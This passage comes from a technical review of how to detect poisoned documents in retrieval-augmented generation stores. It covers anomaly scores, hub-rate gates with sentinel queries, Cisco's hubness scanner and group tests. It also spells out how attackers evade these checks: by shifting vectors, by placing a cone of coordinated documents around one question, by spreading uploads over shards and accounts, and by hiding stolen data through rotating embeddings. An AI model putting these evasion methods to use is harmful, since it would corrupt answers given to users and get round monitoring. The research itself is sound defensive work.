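An LOF near 1 means that a document is about as isolated as its neighbours are. A new document 0.6 from its neighbours gets an LOF of about 3 among the billing articles, which are about 0.2 apart, because (1/0.2)/(1/0.6) = 3. It gets an LOF of about 1 among the articles on the rare product, which are about 0.6 apart. The plain nearest-neighbour score would be 0.6 in both cases.

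Neither a nearest-neighbour score nor LOF helps if the poisoned document lies in a crowded region, because it has many close neighbours there. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack that deliberately moves poisoned medical images towards the centres of dense clusters so that they resemble typical examples. The anomaly detector in that test compared the retrieved items with one another, but these two scores should do no better.

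### Isolation forest

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a vector from the rest. The program takes a sample of trusted vectors, picks a coordinate at random, and splits the sample at a random value between the lowest and highest values of that coordinate. It repeats this on each part until every vector is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. After building many such trees, it sends the new vector through each one and counts the splits. An isolated vector needs fewer of them. If h(x) is the average number of splits and c(n) is the average expected for a sample of n vectors,

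score(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n))

For a sample of 256 vectors, c(n) is about 10.2. A vector that takes 10.2 splits to isolate scores 0.5, which is ordinary, and one that takes five splits scores about 0.71.

Each split uses a single coordinate, so the method works best when a few coordinates have extreme values. A poisoned text is more likely to differ slightly in many coordinates, and a tree with a dozen levels tests only a dozen of the several hundred.

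In *Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Källman and Sjödahl (2026) tried isolation forest on documents from Swedish public bodies. They combined it with HDBSCAN, which groups vectors by density and leaves isolated ones unassigned. Their poisoned documents contained hate speech or prompt injections (instructions addressed to the language model). Such text should stand out from government reports more than a false date would, but the best results came from running text classifiers on every chunk without anomaly detection. For prompt injections in one set of government documents, the classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.592 out of 1. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged documents that are actually poisoned. Using anomaly detection to decide which chunks to classify saved time but reduced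 detection performance. The thesis didn't test isolation forest on false facts.

### Mahalanobis distance

All the distances so far treat every direction alike, but trusted documents may vary a lot in one direction and very little in another. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by dividing the squared deviation in each direction by the variance of trusted documents in that direction. Suppose the variance is 0.04 in one direction and 0.0004 in another. A shift of 0.1 adds 0.01/0.04 = 0.25 to the score in the first direction and 0.01/0.0004 = 25 in the second.

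Xian and colleagues chose this measure because of how their attack moves the vector. Each poisoned document consists of a question followed by any text the attacker wants retrieved, such as fake patient data or harmful treatment advice. They tried 225 combinations of medical collection, encoder, question set and planted text. Depending on the combination, 58 to 100% of the planted documents reached the top 2 results for their question.

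They explain the success by a pattern in the embeddings. When someone adds a text p with an unrelated embedding to a question q, the vector moves mostly at right angles to the question's vector:

E(q followed by p) ≈ E(q) + v, where ⟨v, E(q)⟩ ≈ 0

The inner product with the question therefore hardly changes. Clean documents are much further from the questions that retrieve them. For Contriever, the average angle is about 70°, a cosine similarity of 0.34. The poisoned documents thus differ from clean ones in unusual directions, but straight-line distance did not separate the two groups.

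For this detector, the defender collects clean documents related to the questions that need protection. From their embeddings, the program calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix S, which records how much the embeddings vary in every direction. The score is

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ = (1 − β) S + β (tr(S)/d) I

Here d is the number of dimensions, tr(S)/d is the average variance per dimension, I is the identity matrix, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The second line, called shrinkage, pulls every variance towards the average so that the program never divides by a number close to zero. In the two-direction example, the average variance is 0.0202. With β = 0.1, the smaller variance rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0024, so the shift of 0.1 in that direction adds about 4 to the score instead of 25.

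The detector flags a document whose score exceeds that of 95% of the clean documents. Xian and colleagues report near-perfect detection in almost all their tests, and the detector caught more than 95% of poisoned documents when they used PoisonedRAG. However, both attacks put the question into the document, so the detector may be recognising text that resembles a question. If so, it could miss an attack that leaves the question out and flag a legitimate FAQ page. The clean documents also come from a chosen set of questions, so a legitimate document on a new subject may score as high as a poisoned one.

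### DRS and its re-measured results

Directional Relative Shift (DRS) relies entirely on the directions in which clean documents vary little. Xian, Wang, You and Qi proposed it in an unpublished submission to the ICLR 2025 conference. The procedure has four steps:

1. Encode a set of clean documents and calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix.
2. Find the eigenvectors of that matrix. These are directions at right angles to one another, each with its own variance λ. Keep the directions with the smallest variances.
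3. Measure how far the new document has shifted from μ along each of these directions, relative to the usual spread there.
4. Flag the document if its score exceeds the 99th percentile of the scores of clean documents.

A score of this kind can be written as

score(x) = Σ ⟨vⱼ, x − μ⟩² / λⱼ, summed over the low-variance directions vⱼ

The sum omits the high-variance directions because clean documents are often far from the mean along them. DRS is suited to detecting attacks that make a text differ from the collection in a subtle but consistent way.

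Kumar and Sahaym measured DRS again with their own implementation. They used a 384-dimensional encoder and 40 test questions per collection, and planted five PoisonedRAG documents for each question. For Natural Questions, they used the text released with PoisonedRAG, once with the question in front and once without it.

| Collection | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Miss rate if 5% of legitimate documents are flagged |
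|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.700 | 0.035 | 0.635 |
| Financial | 0.833 | 0.094 | 0.904 |
| Legal | 0.816 | 0.128 | 0.897 |
| Natural Questions | 0.854 | 0.154 | 0.970 |
| Natural Questions, question removed | 0.930 | 0.164 | 0.995 |

On Natural Questions, DRS flagged 14.6% of the poisoned documents and 15.4% of the legitimate ones, about as good as flagging documents at random. Without the question in front, it flagged 7.0% of the poisoned documents and 16.4% of the legitimate ones, so a flagged document was less likely to be poisoned than an unflagged one.

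The medical result is better, but this seems partly due to how the poisoned documents were written. They were about 40 words long, much shorter than the clean medical texts. When Kumar and Sahaym padded them to a normal length with clean sentences with the words shuffled, the miss rate rose to 0.990 and the AUROC was 0.526, close to chance. The store still retrieved 96% of the padded documents for their target questions. When they padded with made-up words instead, the miss rate was 0.605. DRS was therefore detecting text that didn't resemble medical prose, and an attacker can remove that difference by adding ordinary medical vocabulary.

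The threshold should have flagged about 1% of legitimate documents, but it flagged an average of 10.3% across the four collections. A likely reason is that the calibration documents were retrieved for only 20 other questions and didn't cover some of the subjects in the test questions.

These results come from one small encoder and a reimplementation, so DRS may perform differently elsewhere. They also don't directly contradict the near-perfect figures for Mahalanobis distance, a different score tested on different encoders. But the documents in four of the five rows contained the target question, which should have made them easy to detect.

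### Why too few calibration documents ruin the score

In an earlier draft, Kumar and Sahaym reported a miss rate close to zero for DRS. They later found that the program had also flagged most legitimate documents, 94.5% on medical text and 98.5% on Natural Questions. The program had estimated the covariance matrix from 199 documents, although the vectors had 384 dimensions.

A three-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the trusted vectors are (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Their variance in the third coordinate is zero. If a legitimate new document has a third coordinate of 0.05, the score divides by zero, or in practice by a tiny rounding error, which makes the result enormous.

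A set of n documents can vary in at most n − 1 directions. With 199 documents, at most 198 of the 384 directions can vary, so at least 186 have a measured variance of zero. DRS gives priority to these directions, even though their variance is low only because there are too few documents. Nearly every new document has some component along them and gets a very high score. The draft also used different directions to set its threshold than it used for detection, so the threshold didn't correct for the inflated scores.

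Having slightly more documents than dimensions is still not enough. For random data with the same true variance in all d directions, the smallest variance measured from n documents is roughly

(1 − √(d/n))² × the true variance

If the true variance is equal in every direction, the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix estimated from 500 documents in 384 dimensions is about 1.5% of its true value. With ten documents per dimension it is 47%, and with 100 per dimension it is 81%. For an encoder with 3,072 dimensions, ten documents per dimension would require over 30,000 trusted documents.

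For the corrected results in the table, Kumar and Sahaym used at most about 500 documents to find the directions and a separate set to choose the threshold. Using a separate set lowers the false-positive rate because its documents have the same inflated scores as new ones. It doesn't make the directions more accurate, so a larger calibration set might have reduced the miss rates somewhat. Shrinkage, as in the Mahalanobis detector, prevents division by zero but can't recover information that the sample lacks.

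### Vectors altered after encoding

Anomaly detection has worked better when an attacker changes the vectors directly. In Wanger's VectorSmuggle experiments, the attacker hides stolen data in embeddings after the encoder has produced them. Across five encoders, simple anomaly detectors often caught changes that shift the distribution of the vectors. Random noise does this by adding variation in every direction, including those in which clean vectors hardly vary. Scaling changes the vectors' length, and a constant offset moves all the altered vectors the same way.

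Small rotations escaped the detectors for every combination of encoder and collection tested. The attacker splits the coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by a small angle that encodes data. Rotating the pair (0.030, 0.040) by 5°, for example, gives about (0.026, 0.042), which also has length 0.05. Because every pair keeps its length, the whole vector does too. If every pair rotates by 5°, the new vector has a cosine similarity of 0.996 to the original. A vector with 3,072 coordinates has 1,536 pairs, so one bit per pair would hide at most 192 bytes, and Wanger found that the practical amount is well below the theoretical limit.

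Wanger's signature would reveal the rotation. Success against altered vectors doesn't carry over to poisoned text, though, because nobody has altered its vector.

### A true passage and a copy with one fact changed

Consider again the correct passage on the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* and the copy that gives 24 episodes instead of 23. Suppose their embeddings, a and b, have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.98. (This figure is only an assumption. A defender can find the real one by encoding both texts.) The distance between them is then

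|a − b| = √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.20

Replacing the original vector a with the copy b changes the distance to any third vector by at most 0.20, and usually by much less. If the difference between a and b points in a random direction in 384 dimensions, the similarity to a third vector changes by about 0.20/√384, or 0.01. A neighbour at a distance of 0.80 from the original would typically be between 0.79 and 0.81 from the copy. This difference is far too small for a nearest-neighbour score to separate the copy from the original.

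If the original is among the trusted documents, the copy may look safer than an average new document because it has a trusted neighbour only 0.20 away. A check for near-duplicates would find the copy, but it would also flag legitimate corrections and updated versions.

Mahalanobis distance and DRS could react more strongly because they magnify shifts in low-variance directions. This would help only if a false number moved the vector in a direction that true numbers don't, and there is little reason to expect that. Other seasons and other series do have 24 episodes, and passages that report them correctly contain the same words. If the fourth season had run to 24 episodes, the altered passage would be true, but its text and vector would be the same, and so would any score computed from that vector and a fixed set of trusted vectors.

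Kumar and Sahaym tested this kind of attack by changing only the target fact in real passages and matching their length to that of clean documents. Their classifier uses embeddings, wording, length and the other retrieved documents. On Natural Questions, it had an AUROC of 0.990 for PoisonedRAG documents without the question in front, but 0.518 for the edited passages, 86.2% of which were still retrieved for their target questions. On financial text, the AUROC was 0.511. Legal text was an exception, where the classifier missed only 49.7% of the edited passages.

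The classifier had more information than any score in this section, so its failure is strong evidence against relying on the vector alone. But for the Natural Questions test, Kumar and Sahaym trained it on PoisonedRAG-style documents from other collections, not on documents with one fact changed. A classifier trained on such edits might do better if the attacker's editing left a consistent pattern in the wording. However, it would then be detecting the editing style, and a careful person who changed 23 to 24 by hand would leave no such pattern.

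## Scoring a document by how many queries retrieve it

The scores so far compare a document with other documents. A hub rate instead measures how many queries retrieve the document, and an adversarial hub only works if many queries retrieve it. But the defender has to choose representative queries in advance.

### From sentinel queries to a decision

For each sentinel query, a gate based on hub rate records a bar, which is the similarity between the query and its k-th best stored document. It then calculates h(d), the share of sentinel queries for which a new document d exceeds the bar. The gate admits the document if h(d) is below a limit and otherwise quarantines it for review.

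In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma applied this to 100,000 documents, mostly on finance and biomedicine, with k = 10. About 5,070 of their 5,571 sentinels were questions that came with the collections. The other 500 were the centres of document clusters, which cover subjects missing from the questions. They set the limit at 0.0007, the value that flagged 1% of a random sample of 5,000 documents.

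Since 0.0007 × 5,571 = 3.9, a document that would enter the top 10 for three sentinels passes, and one that would enter it for four does not. The cutoff may instead be five, because the published limit is rounded and the paper is inconsistent about a document that exactly reaches it, which the algorithm quarantines and the text admits. Four is well above the average of 0.56, which is the sentinels' 55,710 top-10 places divided by the 100,000 documents. That average falls as the store grows, so a defender with a million documents and the same sentinels can't reuse the limit.

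With so few matches, chance affects which documents pass. If the sentinels are a random sample of real queries, a document retrieved for one real query in a thousand would match 5.6 sentinels on average, but in about one sample in five it would match three or fewer and pass. Duplicate sentinels cause the opposite error. If the sentinels include the same popular question in four wordings, a good new answer to it could be quarantined as a hub.

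More sentinels make the score more reliable. Pathak and Sharma compared two rankings of documents, one by hub rate and one by how many of all the available queries retrieve each document. The rank correlation was 0.77 with half of the queries as sentinels, 0.92 with 8,000 sentinels and 0.98 with every query as a sentinel.

### Robust z-scores

A raw hub rate doesn't show whether it is unusual for the collection. The standard remedy is a z-score, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. But a strong hub raises both of these numbers and so partly hides itself. A robust z-score uses medians:

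z(d) = (h(d) − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the hub rates from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve.

Suppose ten documents appear in the results of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 200 sentinel queries, respectively. The mean is 22.7 and the standard deviation is 59.1, so the last document has an ordinary z-score of only 3.0. Its score would still be 3.0 if it appeared for 2,000 queries. The median is 3 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1, which gives the document a robust z-score of 133.

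The robust version fails when most documents match no sentinel, because the median and MAD are then both zero. Pathak and Sharma avoid this in their topic-level score by never dividing by less than 1/n, where n is the number of sentinels on the topic. If a topic has 20 sentinels and most documents match none of them, a document that matches two of them gets a z-score of (2/20)/(1/20) = 2, which is just the number of matches.

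### Cisco's scanner

In February 2026, Cisco released its open-source Adversarial Hubness Detector, which scans a vector database that is already in use. In Habler and colleagues' tests, each scan ran 10,000 queries and recorded the top 20 results for each. Half of the queries were the embeddings of random stored items and half were cluster centres, though the tool can also use real queries. Ranking high or matching a query very closely adds more to a document's score than barely entering the top 20.

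The main detector turns these weighted counts into robust z-scores. A second one measures how widely a document's matches spread across subjects. The program sorts the queries into C clusters and calculates the share p of the document's matches that falls in each:

spread = −Σ p log p / log C

The spread is 0 if all matches fall in one cluster and 1 if they are divided equally among all the clusters. With four clusters, a document whose matches are split evenly between two has a spread of 0.5. Ordinary documents should score low because each is about a particular topic.

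The stability detector makes small random changes to the queries and checks whether a document still appears in the results. A hub near the centre of the query embeddings should keep its matches, while an ordinary document should lose some. The detector tests only the 200 documents with the highest hub scores. Another detector looks for near-duplicates, in case an attacker plants several copies of a hub.

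The scanner can also calculate hub scores separately for each domain, using metadata labels or clusters of queries. In stores that mix text with images or sound, it counts how often a document appears in results for queries of another type. This matters because an image moved towards the centre of the text queries can be closer to a typical query than the correct image is. In ImageBind, an encoder for several media, Zhang and colleagues found that such an image reached a cosine similarity of 0.392 with text queries in general, while images averaged 0.311 with their own captions.

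By default, the combined score gives the hub z-score a weight of 1, the domain and cross-media scores 0.5 each, spread 0.3 and stability 0.2. The tool labels the top 1% of documents high risk. The label is based on rank and isn't evidence of an attack, since 10,000 documents in a clean store of a million would also get it. In Cisco's announcement of the tool, Chang, Habler and Narajala recommend scanning the text of a flagged document for malicious content.

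### Reading the scanner's results

Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. The top ten items by score (0.2%) included nine planted hubs. The top 20 (0.4%) included all ten, so half of the items a reviewer would see were legitimate. In a collection of financial texts, the top five items were the five planted hubs. All these hubs were meant for every kind of query, and the program that built them did not account for the detector.

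The ablations, which switch detectors on and off, suggest that hub frequency and spread account for most of the detection. On one image collection, hub frequency alone found 80% of the hubs in the top 0.2%. Adding spread raised this to 100%, but the full set of detectors found only 90%. With ten hubs, that drop is a single hub, so the test can't show that the extra detectors do harm, but it also provides no evidence that they help with this attack.

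Spread helped because the planted hubs had an average spread score of 0.92. Hubs aimed at a single domain averaged 0.06, so this detector lowers their combined score relative to broad hubs.

The stability result is harder to interpret. Habler and colleagues also made hubs by averaging document embeddings. These hubs lost or gained up to 68% of their matches when the queries changed, compared with less than 4% for hubs built by optimisation. The stability detector, as they define it, treats stability as suspicious, so it should give fragile hubs a lower score, but they conclude that it catches them. The ablation also used noise of 0.15 per coordinate instead of the default 0.01. In 512 dimensions, this noise has a length of about 3.4, compared with 1 for a normalised query, so the altered queries were mostly noise.

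More hubs also made each one harder to detect. The AUROC of the hub z-score was 1.0 in all five collections tested when hubs made up at most 2% of the store. At 10%, it averaged 0.92 and fell to 0.76 on a collection of computer code. Habler and colleagues attribute the decline to a shift in the baseline. Competition among hubs probably also contributes, because 500 hubs can't all appear in the same 20 places.

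To estimate false alarms, they scanned a million MS MARCO passages with no planted hubs. One passage in a thousand scored above 5.0, and none reached 10. Hubs in the earlier tests had scored between 13 and 17, and they suggest investigating anything above 10. The scan supports the claim that clean passages rarely score that high, but it doesn't show that a hub in a store of this size would, because the earlier hubs came from other, much smaller collections.

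Habler and colleagues note that their result depends on how well the sampled queries match real ones, that a document retrieved for few queries may escape detection, and that they haven't tested attackers who adapt to the scanner.

### A gate that updates with every write

Pathak and Sharma's June 2026 gate scores each document before admitting it, so none goes unscored between scans. But its thresholds must stay current, because each admitted document can raise some of them. Recalculating all of them took 4.2 seconds with 80,000 documents, which is too long to repeat at every write.

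The gate therefore keeps a list of the 50 best similarities for each sentinel, although the bar is only the tenth-best. When a document enters the store, the program adds its similarity to each list where it ranks high enough. When someone deletes a document, the program removes its entries and the next ones move up. It searches the store again only if a list falls below ten entries. In the earlier three-dimensional example, admitting Y raises the bar for Q1 from 0.64 to 0.80. If Y is later deleted, the bar returns to 0.64 without a search, because C's similarity is still in the list. The updated bars matched a full recalculation exactly, and an insertion took about 0.72 milliseconds at every store size tested.

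Scoring and updating together took 3.1% of the time needed to add a document, and would take a larger share with a faster encoder. The gate slowed the system more under heavy load, reducing throughput from 4,951 to 3,523 documents a second when eight threads were adding documents at once.

Pathak and Sharma tested two kinds of hub made directly as vectors. The gate caught all 24 universal hubs, which target queries of every kind. The other hubs targeted one topic, with a penalty λ that kept them away from queries on other topics. The attackers' queries were always different from the sentinels.

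| Penalty λ | Queries on the target topic that retrieve the hub | Share of all sentinels matched | Hubs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 21.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 6.6% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 1.1% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 7% | below 0.1% | 35.5% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reported recall of 1.0 was measured at λ = 2, the setting chosen in advance as decisive. Pathak and Sharma call a hub effective if at least 20% of the topic's queries retrieve it, which excludes the last two rows. That threshold is reasonable for an attacker who wants to dominate a topic. But a hub retrieved for 7% of questions about, say, a company's refunds could still do harm, and the gate missed nearly two thirds of the hubs retrieved at that rate.

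Hubs made of actual tokens were somewhat harder to catch, with recall averaging 0.91 over five runs (range 0.79 to 1.00). The choice of encoder made a larger difference. With E5-large, the most anisotropic of the five encoders tested, the gate caught only 58% of single-topic hubs, even when the hubs were vectors rather than actual tokens.

### False alarms on natural hubs

The gate flagged 86% of natural hubs, which follows almost directly from how Pathak and Sharma set its limit. These hubs were the 1% of documents that the available queries retrieved most often. The gate also ranks documents by how many queries retrieve them and flags about the top 1%, so it will mostly flag the same documents. In a second collection, of general web and encyclopedia text, it flagged 94% of natural hubs.

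An overall false-positive rate of 1% therefore understates the harm to users. Quarantining a page that nobody reads hardly affects them, but the natural hubs include the pages that answer the most questions.

Pathak and Sharma conclude that the hub rate can't separate natural hubs from adversarial ones and that doing so requires provenance. In their data, however, the separation is clearer for strong attacks. The median natural hub matched 0.11% of sentinels, and 99% of natural hubs matched no more than 0.29%, while adversarial hubs made with λ = 2 matched 6.6% on average. A limit of 0.3%, or 17 sentinels, would admit nearly all natural hubs and should still stop most attacks of that strength. The gap between natural and adversarial hubs is even wider for the universal image hubs that Zhang and colleagues built.

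The higher limit would miss more of the weaker hubs, since the gate already misses some at λ = 4 with a limit of about four. A defender could use both limits, rejecting documents above the upper one and checking the source or content of those in between.

### Whether to scan each domain separately

Habler and colleagues found domain scans necessary, but Pathak and Sharma found them useless. In Habler and colleagues' test, described earlier, harmless hubs filled the reviewer's whole list, but a scan using only queries from the attacked domain found all ten poisoned hubs.

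Pathak and Sharma compared their gate with a topic-level gate, which scores each topic separately and uses the worst result. On the vector hubs in their main runs, the topic-level gate caught no more than theirs with any of five encoders or in either collection. Repeated runs gave an average gain of 0.018, which was not statistically reliable. On hubs made of tokens, the topic-level gate had a recall of 0.85, compared with 0.91 for theirs. With the MiniLM encoder, it also flagged 33% of ordinary overview passages.

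They attribute this to anisotropy. If the queries on each topic point in roughly the same direction as queries in general, moving a vector towards one topic also moves it towards the others, so a hub can't be prominent in one topic and invisible in the rest.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each test uses scores to select documents. Cisco's reviewer could inspect only 0.2% of the collection, so harmless hubs could take the place of poisoned ones. Pathak and Sharma's gate flags every document that scores above a limit, about 1% of them, so harmless hubs don't prevent it from flagging poisoned ones. In a collection of about 5,000 items, Cisco's AUROC of 0.995 means that an average of 25 harmless items ranked above each poisoned one. A reviewer who inspected 1%, or 50 items, would probably have found most of the poisoned hubs without a domain scan.

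The number of queries per domain probably matters too. Pathak and Sharma divided their sentinel queries among hundreds of topics, with about 16 in each topic that had any, so one chance match changes a topic's hub rate by about six percentage points. A scan of a few large domains with hundreds of queries each would be much less noisy.

Some single-topic hubs are rarely retrieved for queries on other topics. Zhang and colleagues built image hubs for queries that contain a chosen word. These hubs reached the top 10 for 61.7% of the target queries but only 0.7% of all queries. In a gallery of 5,000 images, the average image reaches the top 10 for 0.2% of queries, so a count over all queries would hardly distinguish these hubs from ordinary images. Their hubs for clusters of similar queries were more conspicuous, reaching the top 10 for nearly 100% of target queries and 18.4% of all queries.

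Pathak and Sharma themselves found an exception in a collection of COVID-19 research with only 50 queries, where both gates could miss a hub. The topic-level gate did worse than the overall one because legitimate documents in such a narrow field also appear in the results for most queries.

A domain scan is therefore most useful when reviewers can inspect only a few documents and the store has a few distinct domains, each with plenty of queries. It would also require more checks than in Cisco's test, which scanned only the domain under attack. One of the image collections has 5,010 items in 101 domains, so inspecting ten items in each domain would mean up to 1,010 checks.

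### When users' queries drift away from the sentinels

Sentinels represent the questions people were asking when the defender chose the sentinels. Suppose a company launches a new product and adds a general troubleshooting page to its support store before any specific articles. The page may be the best match for almost every question about the product, but no sentinel is about the product, so the page's hub rate is near zero.

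Pathak (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Redundancy*, calculates how long such a page stays undetected if the defender turns new user queries into sentinels. The gate in that study rejects a document once T sentinels would retrieve it. With BGE-large, the encoder also used for the June gate, T was 14 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Let c be the number of existing sentinels that already retrieve the page, m the number of queries needed to recognise a new subject, and r the number of matches that each added query contributes. The number of users' queries that retrieve the page before the gate can reject it is at least

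p m + (T − c)/r, with the fraction rounded up

where p is the share of queries on the new subject that retrieve the page. In one test with real biomedical queries, T = 14, c = 2, m = 5, and p and r were both 1. The formula gives 5 + 12 = 17, which is what Pathak observed. Faster software can't reduce this number, because the defender learns about the new subject only from the queries that retrieve the page. The gate must also score the page again after admission, since at the time of writing it looked harmless.

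The problem gets much worse if the program that maintains sentinels stops adding them once a subject has one, a common shortcut based on the assumption that the subject is now covered. In this example, the page then has only three matches, so it never reaches 14 and is still being retrieved when the test ends after 1,000 queries.

Pathak also replayed Wikipedia reading data from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Sentinels from November and December 2019 left five new subjects poorly covered in March and April 2020, and the formula predicted each subject's exposure exactly. The exact fit is limited evidence for the formula, because in the simulation each query that retrieves the hub also counts as a new match against it. Four other subjects gave a better test, since Pathak measured p separately before predicting exposure. The predictions ranged from 15.2 to 17.5 queries, and all were within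 0.5 of the result.

Drift doesn't always create a coverage gap. No subject was poorly covered in six consecutive months of Wikipedia data from 2023, and with the encoder E5-base the old sentinels covered all four test subjects. The gap also closes as legitimate documents arrive and outrank the hub. In the biomedical test, exposure fell from 17 queries to five once all the subject's own documents were in the store.

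An inaccurate index can prevent the gate from rejecting a hub. Pathak counted matches by searching an index of 8.8 million passages, as users' queries do. At settings where the index found less than half of the true top 10, it often failed to return the hub for the sentinels, and in some configurations the gate never rejected it. Comparing the document directly with each sentinel's exact bar fixed this at every setting and took 0.04 milliseconds per document with 5,000 sentinels.

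Some systems use reference queries to lower the ranking of popular documents instead of removing them. Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, query-bank normalisation. It reduced the share of queries for which a universal hub came first from 85.1% to zero, but hubs aimed at a cluster of similar queries still came first for 95.3% of their target queries. In Pathak's biomedical test, two such methods never removed the hub from the results, even with updated reference queries. They also lowered the scores of the hub's neighbours, which match the same queries, so the hub's rank barely changed.

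### A document aimed at one query

A poisoned document written for one question needs to match only that question. If the question is one of the 5,571 sentinels, the document's hub rate is 1/5,571, or 0.00018, about a quarter of the limit. If it isn't, the hub rate can be zero.

In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma tested the most direct version, a document whose embedding equals that of the target query. The gate admitted it for 50.6% of 10,200 queries, and for 89.9% in a collection of general web text. It caught the rest because their target queries have many neighbours among the sentinels, so a document with the same embedding as the target also enters the top 10 for those neighbours. The gate admitted the document for 60.9% of queries far from the average direction of all queries, and for 38.4% of those close to it.

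These catches are easy to avoid. If q is the target query and μ the average direction, the attacker can use

d = (q − βμ) / |q − βμ|

which moves the document slightly away from the other queries. For the targets where the gate had caught the direct version, a median β of 0.20 was enough to pass. The document still had a cosine of 0.986 with its target, far above the typical bar of 0.68. Several such documents together can fill the whole top 10.

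A stricter limit would not help. With the limit at a single sentinel, the gate would quarantine every new document that gives one of the ten best answers to any sentinel query, and it would still admit a poisoned document whose target question resembles no sentinel query.

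## Detecting several coordinated documents before any query arrives

A document aimed at one question can pass a gate based on hub rate, but it fills only one of the ten places in the results, so an attacker needs ten documents to fill them all. In *Coverage Is Not Containment* (August 2026), Pathak and Sharma ask whether a defender could recognise such documents on arrival by examining them as a group. They conclude that no test based on embeddings and sentinel queries can do this at an acceptable false-positive rate.

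Pathak and Sharma attack their own gate, which they proposed in June. They suggested then adding a monitor for inconspicuous documents that converge on one region, but they did not test attacks that use several documents.

### Ten documents around one question

The attacker in these experiments knows the encoder, the sentinels and the gate's limit, and works directly with vectors:

1. Start from the shifted vector described earlier, which is still close to the target question but passes the gate.
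2. Make ten copies of the shifted vector and push each one a distance δ in its own random direction, at right angles to the vector.
3. Scale the results to length 1.

The ten documents form a cone around the question. They are close enough to be its best matches, but few sentinels lie near them, so each document has a low hub rate. In 1,024 dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles to one another, so the pushes also separate the documents from each other. The cosine similarities are

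document to centre of the cone = 1/√(1 + δ²)

document to document ≈ 1/(1 + δ²)

With δ = 0.10, these are 0.995 and 0.99.

One document took one place in the top 10, three took three, and ten took an average of 9.96 places. With a real HNSW index, ten documents took 9.9 places. The attack doesn't get harder as the store grows, unless the new documents include better matches for the target question.

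When an attacker's documents fill the top 10 results, the language model usually repeats their claim in its answer. In the plain-prose version of the attack described earlier, it did so for 88% of the targets. Those documents had to pass only the gate that scores each document separately.

### Testing an upload as a group

Pathak and Sharma then added two group statistics. The first is the average similarity between a document and the documents most similar to it in the same upload. They compared attacks with bulk uploads of real documents on one topic and set the threshold to flag 1% of these. The test caught every narrow cone, because ten documents with a mutual similarity of 0.99 are far more alike than ten real articles on one topic.

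An attacker can respond by widening the cone, so the second statistic counts how often a document shares a sentinel with others in the upload. Suppose four documents uploaded together would all enter the top 10 for sentinel A, and two of them would also enter the top 10 for sentinel B. Each of those two shares A with three documents and B with one, so its count is 4.

The table shows how many of the ten places the attacker kept in one run with all three tests applied. The similarities are calculated from the formulas above.

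| Width δ | Similarity to centre | Similarity to each other | Places kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.93 or more | 0.86 or more | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 4.6 |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 3.1 |

At a width of 1.00, a third of the documents are too far from the question to reach the top 10. With the best width, the attacker kept an average of 4.5 places over five runs. On a second collection, of general web text, the average was 7.8.

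Under stricter limits, the attacker still kept about 4.5 places at every false-positive rate the defender could choose up to 10%. The attack stopped working only when the defender flagged any two documents that shared a sentinel, but that rule also flagged every legitimate upload. Using 1,114 sentinels instead of 5,570 let the attacker keep 8.8 places.

Halving the attacker's share of the results may not halve the harm. Zhurekbay and colleagues changed most answers on two models with one planted document among 19 clean ones, so four or five planted documents in the top 10 could well be enough to change an answer. Nobody measured how often the model repeats the attacker's claim when about five of the top 10 documents are honest.

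Pathak and Sharma repeated the experiment with five encoders:

| Encoder | Single documents admitted | Places kept after the group tests |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 61% | 8.3 |
| BGE-base | 74% | 8.7 |
| BGE-large | 69% | 8.8 |
| GTE-large | 78% | 7.6 |
| E5-large | 9% | 9.3 |

The encoder sweep used new sentinels and limits for each encoder, so its figures aren't comparable with the main result. With BGE-large, for example, the attacker kept 4.5 places in one experiment and 8.8 in the other. The sweep supports the claim that the attack survives on every encoder tested, but it can't show which encoder is safest. It also shows that a gate can reject nearly all single documents, as with E5-large, and still let through most of a coordinated attack.

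### Splitting an upload across time and machines

The group tests took 0.29 milliseconds per document, about a tenth of the time needed to insert one into the index. But they can only compare documents that arrive together, so the defender again has to either delay new documents until a batch has accumulated or admit them before testing, which leaves the system exposed in the meantime.

An attacker can also add the documents slowly and from different accounts. A longer comparison window would cover slower attacks, but it would also contain more legitimate documents on the same topic. *CleanBase* examines the whole store instead of a window, so it has to distinguish a planted group from all the stored legitimate documents on the topic.

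Group tests can also miss coordinated documents in large stores, which divide their vectors among several machines, each holding one part, or shard. If every shard tests only its own new documents, an attacker can evade the tests by spreading ten documents over ten shards, so that no shard has two of them to compare. How easy this is depends on how the store assigns documents. If it does so at random, ten documents all land on different shards about 63% of the time with 100 shards, but almost never with ten. A shared record of new documents would allow comparisons across shards, although Pathak and Sharma leave open how to keep one consistent across machines without delaying detection.

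Group tests can use traces of coordination other than similarity. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, examined the entries that an AI agent retrieves from its memory and looked for shared authors, bursts of writing and shared context labels. Their system found 99% of coordinated attacks but flagged 9.6% of clean sets. Its recall fell to 87% when the attacker spread out the writing times, to 73% when the attacker rotated authors, and to 47% when the attacker hid all three traces.

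### A limit on every test of this kind

A different group statistic might do better than these two. Pathak and Sharma argue that none can do much better, because of a general limit:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(attack batches, legitimate batches)

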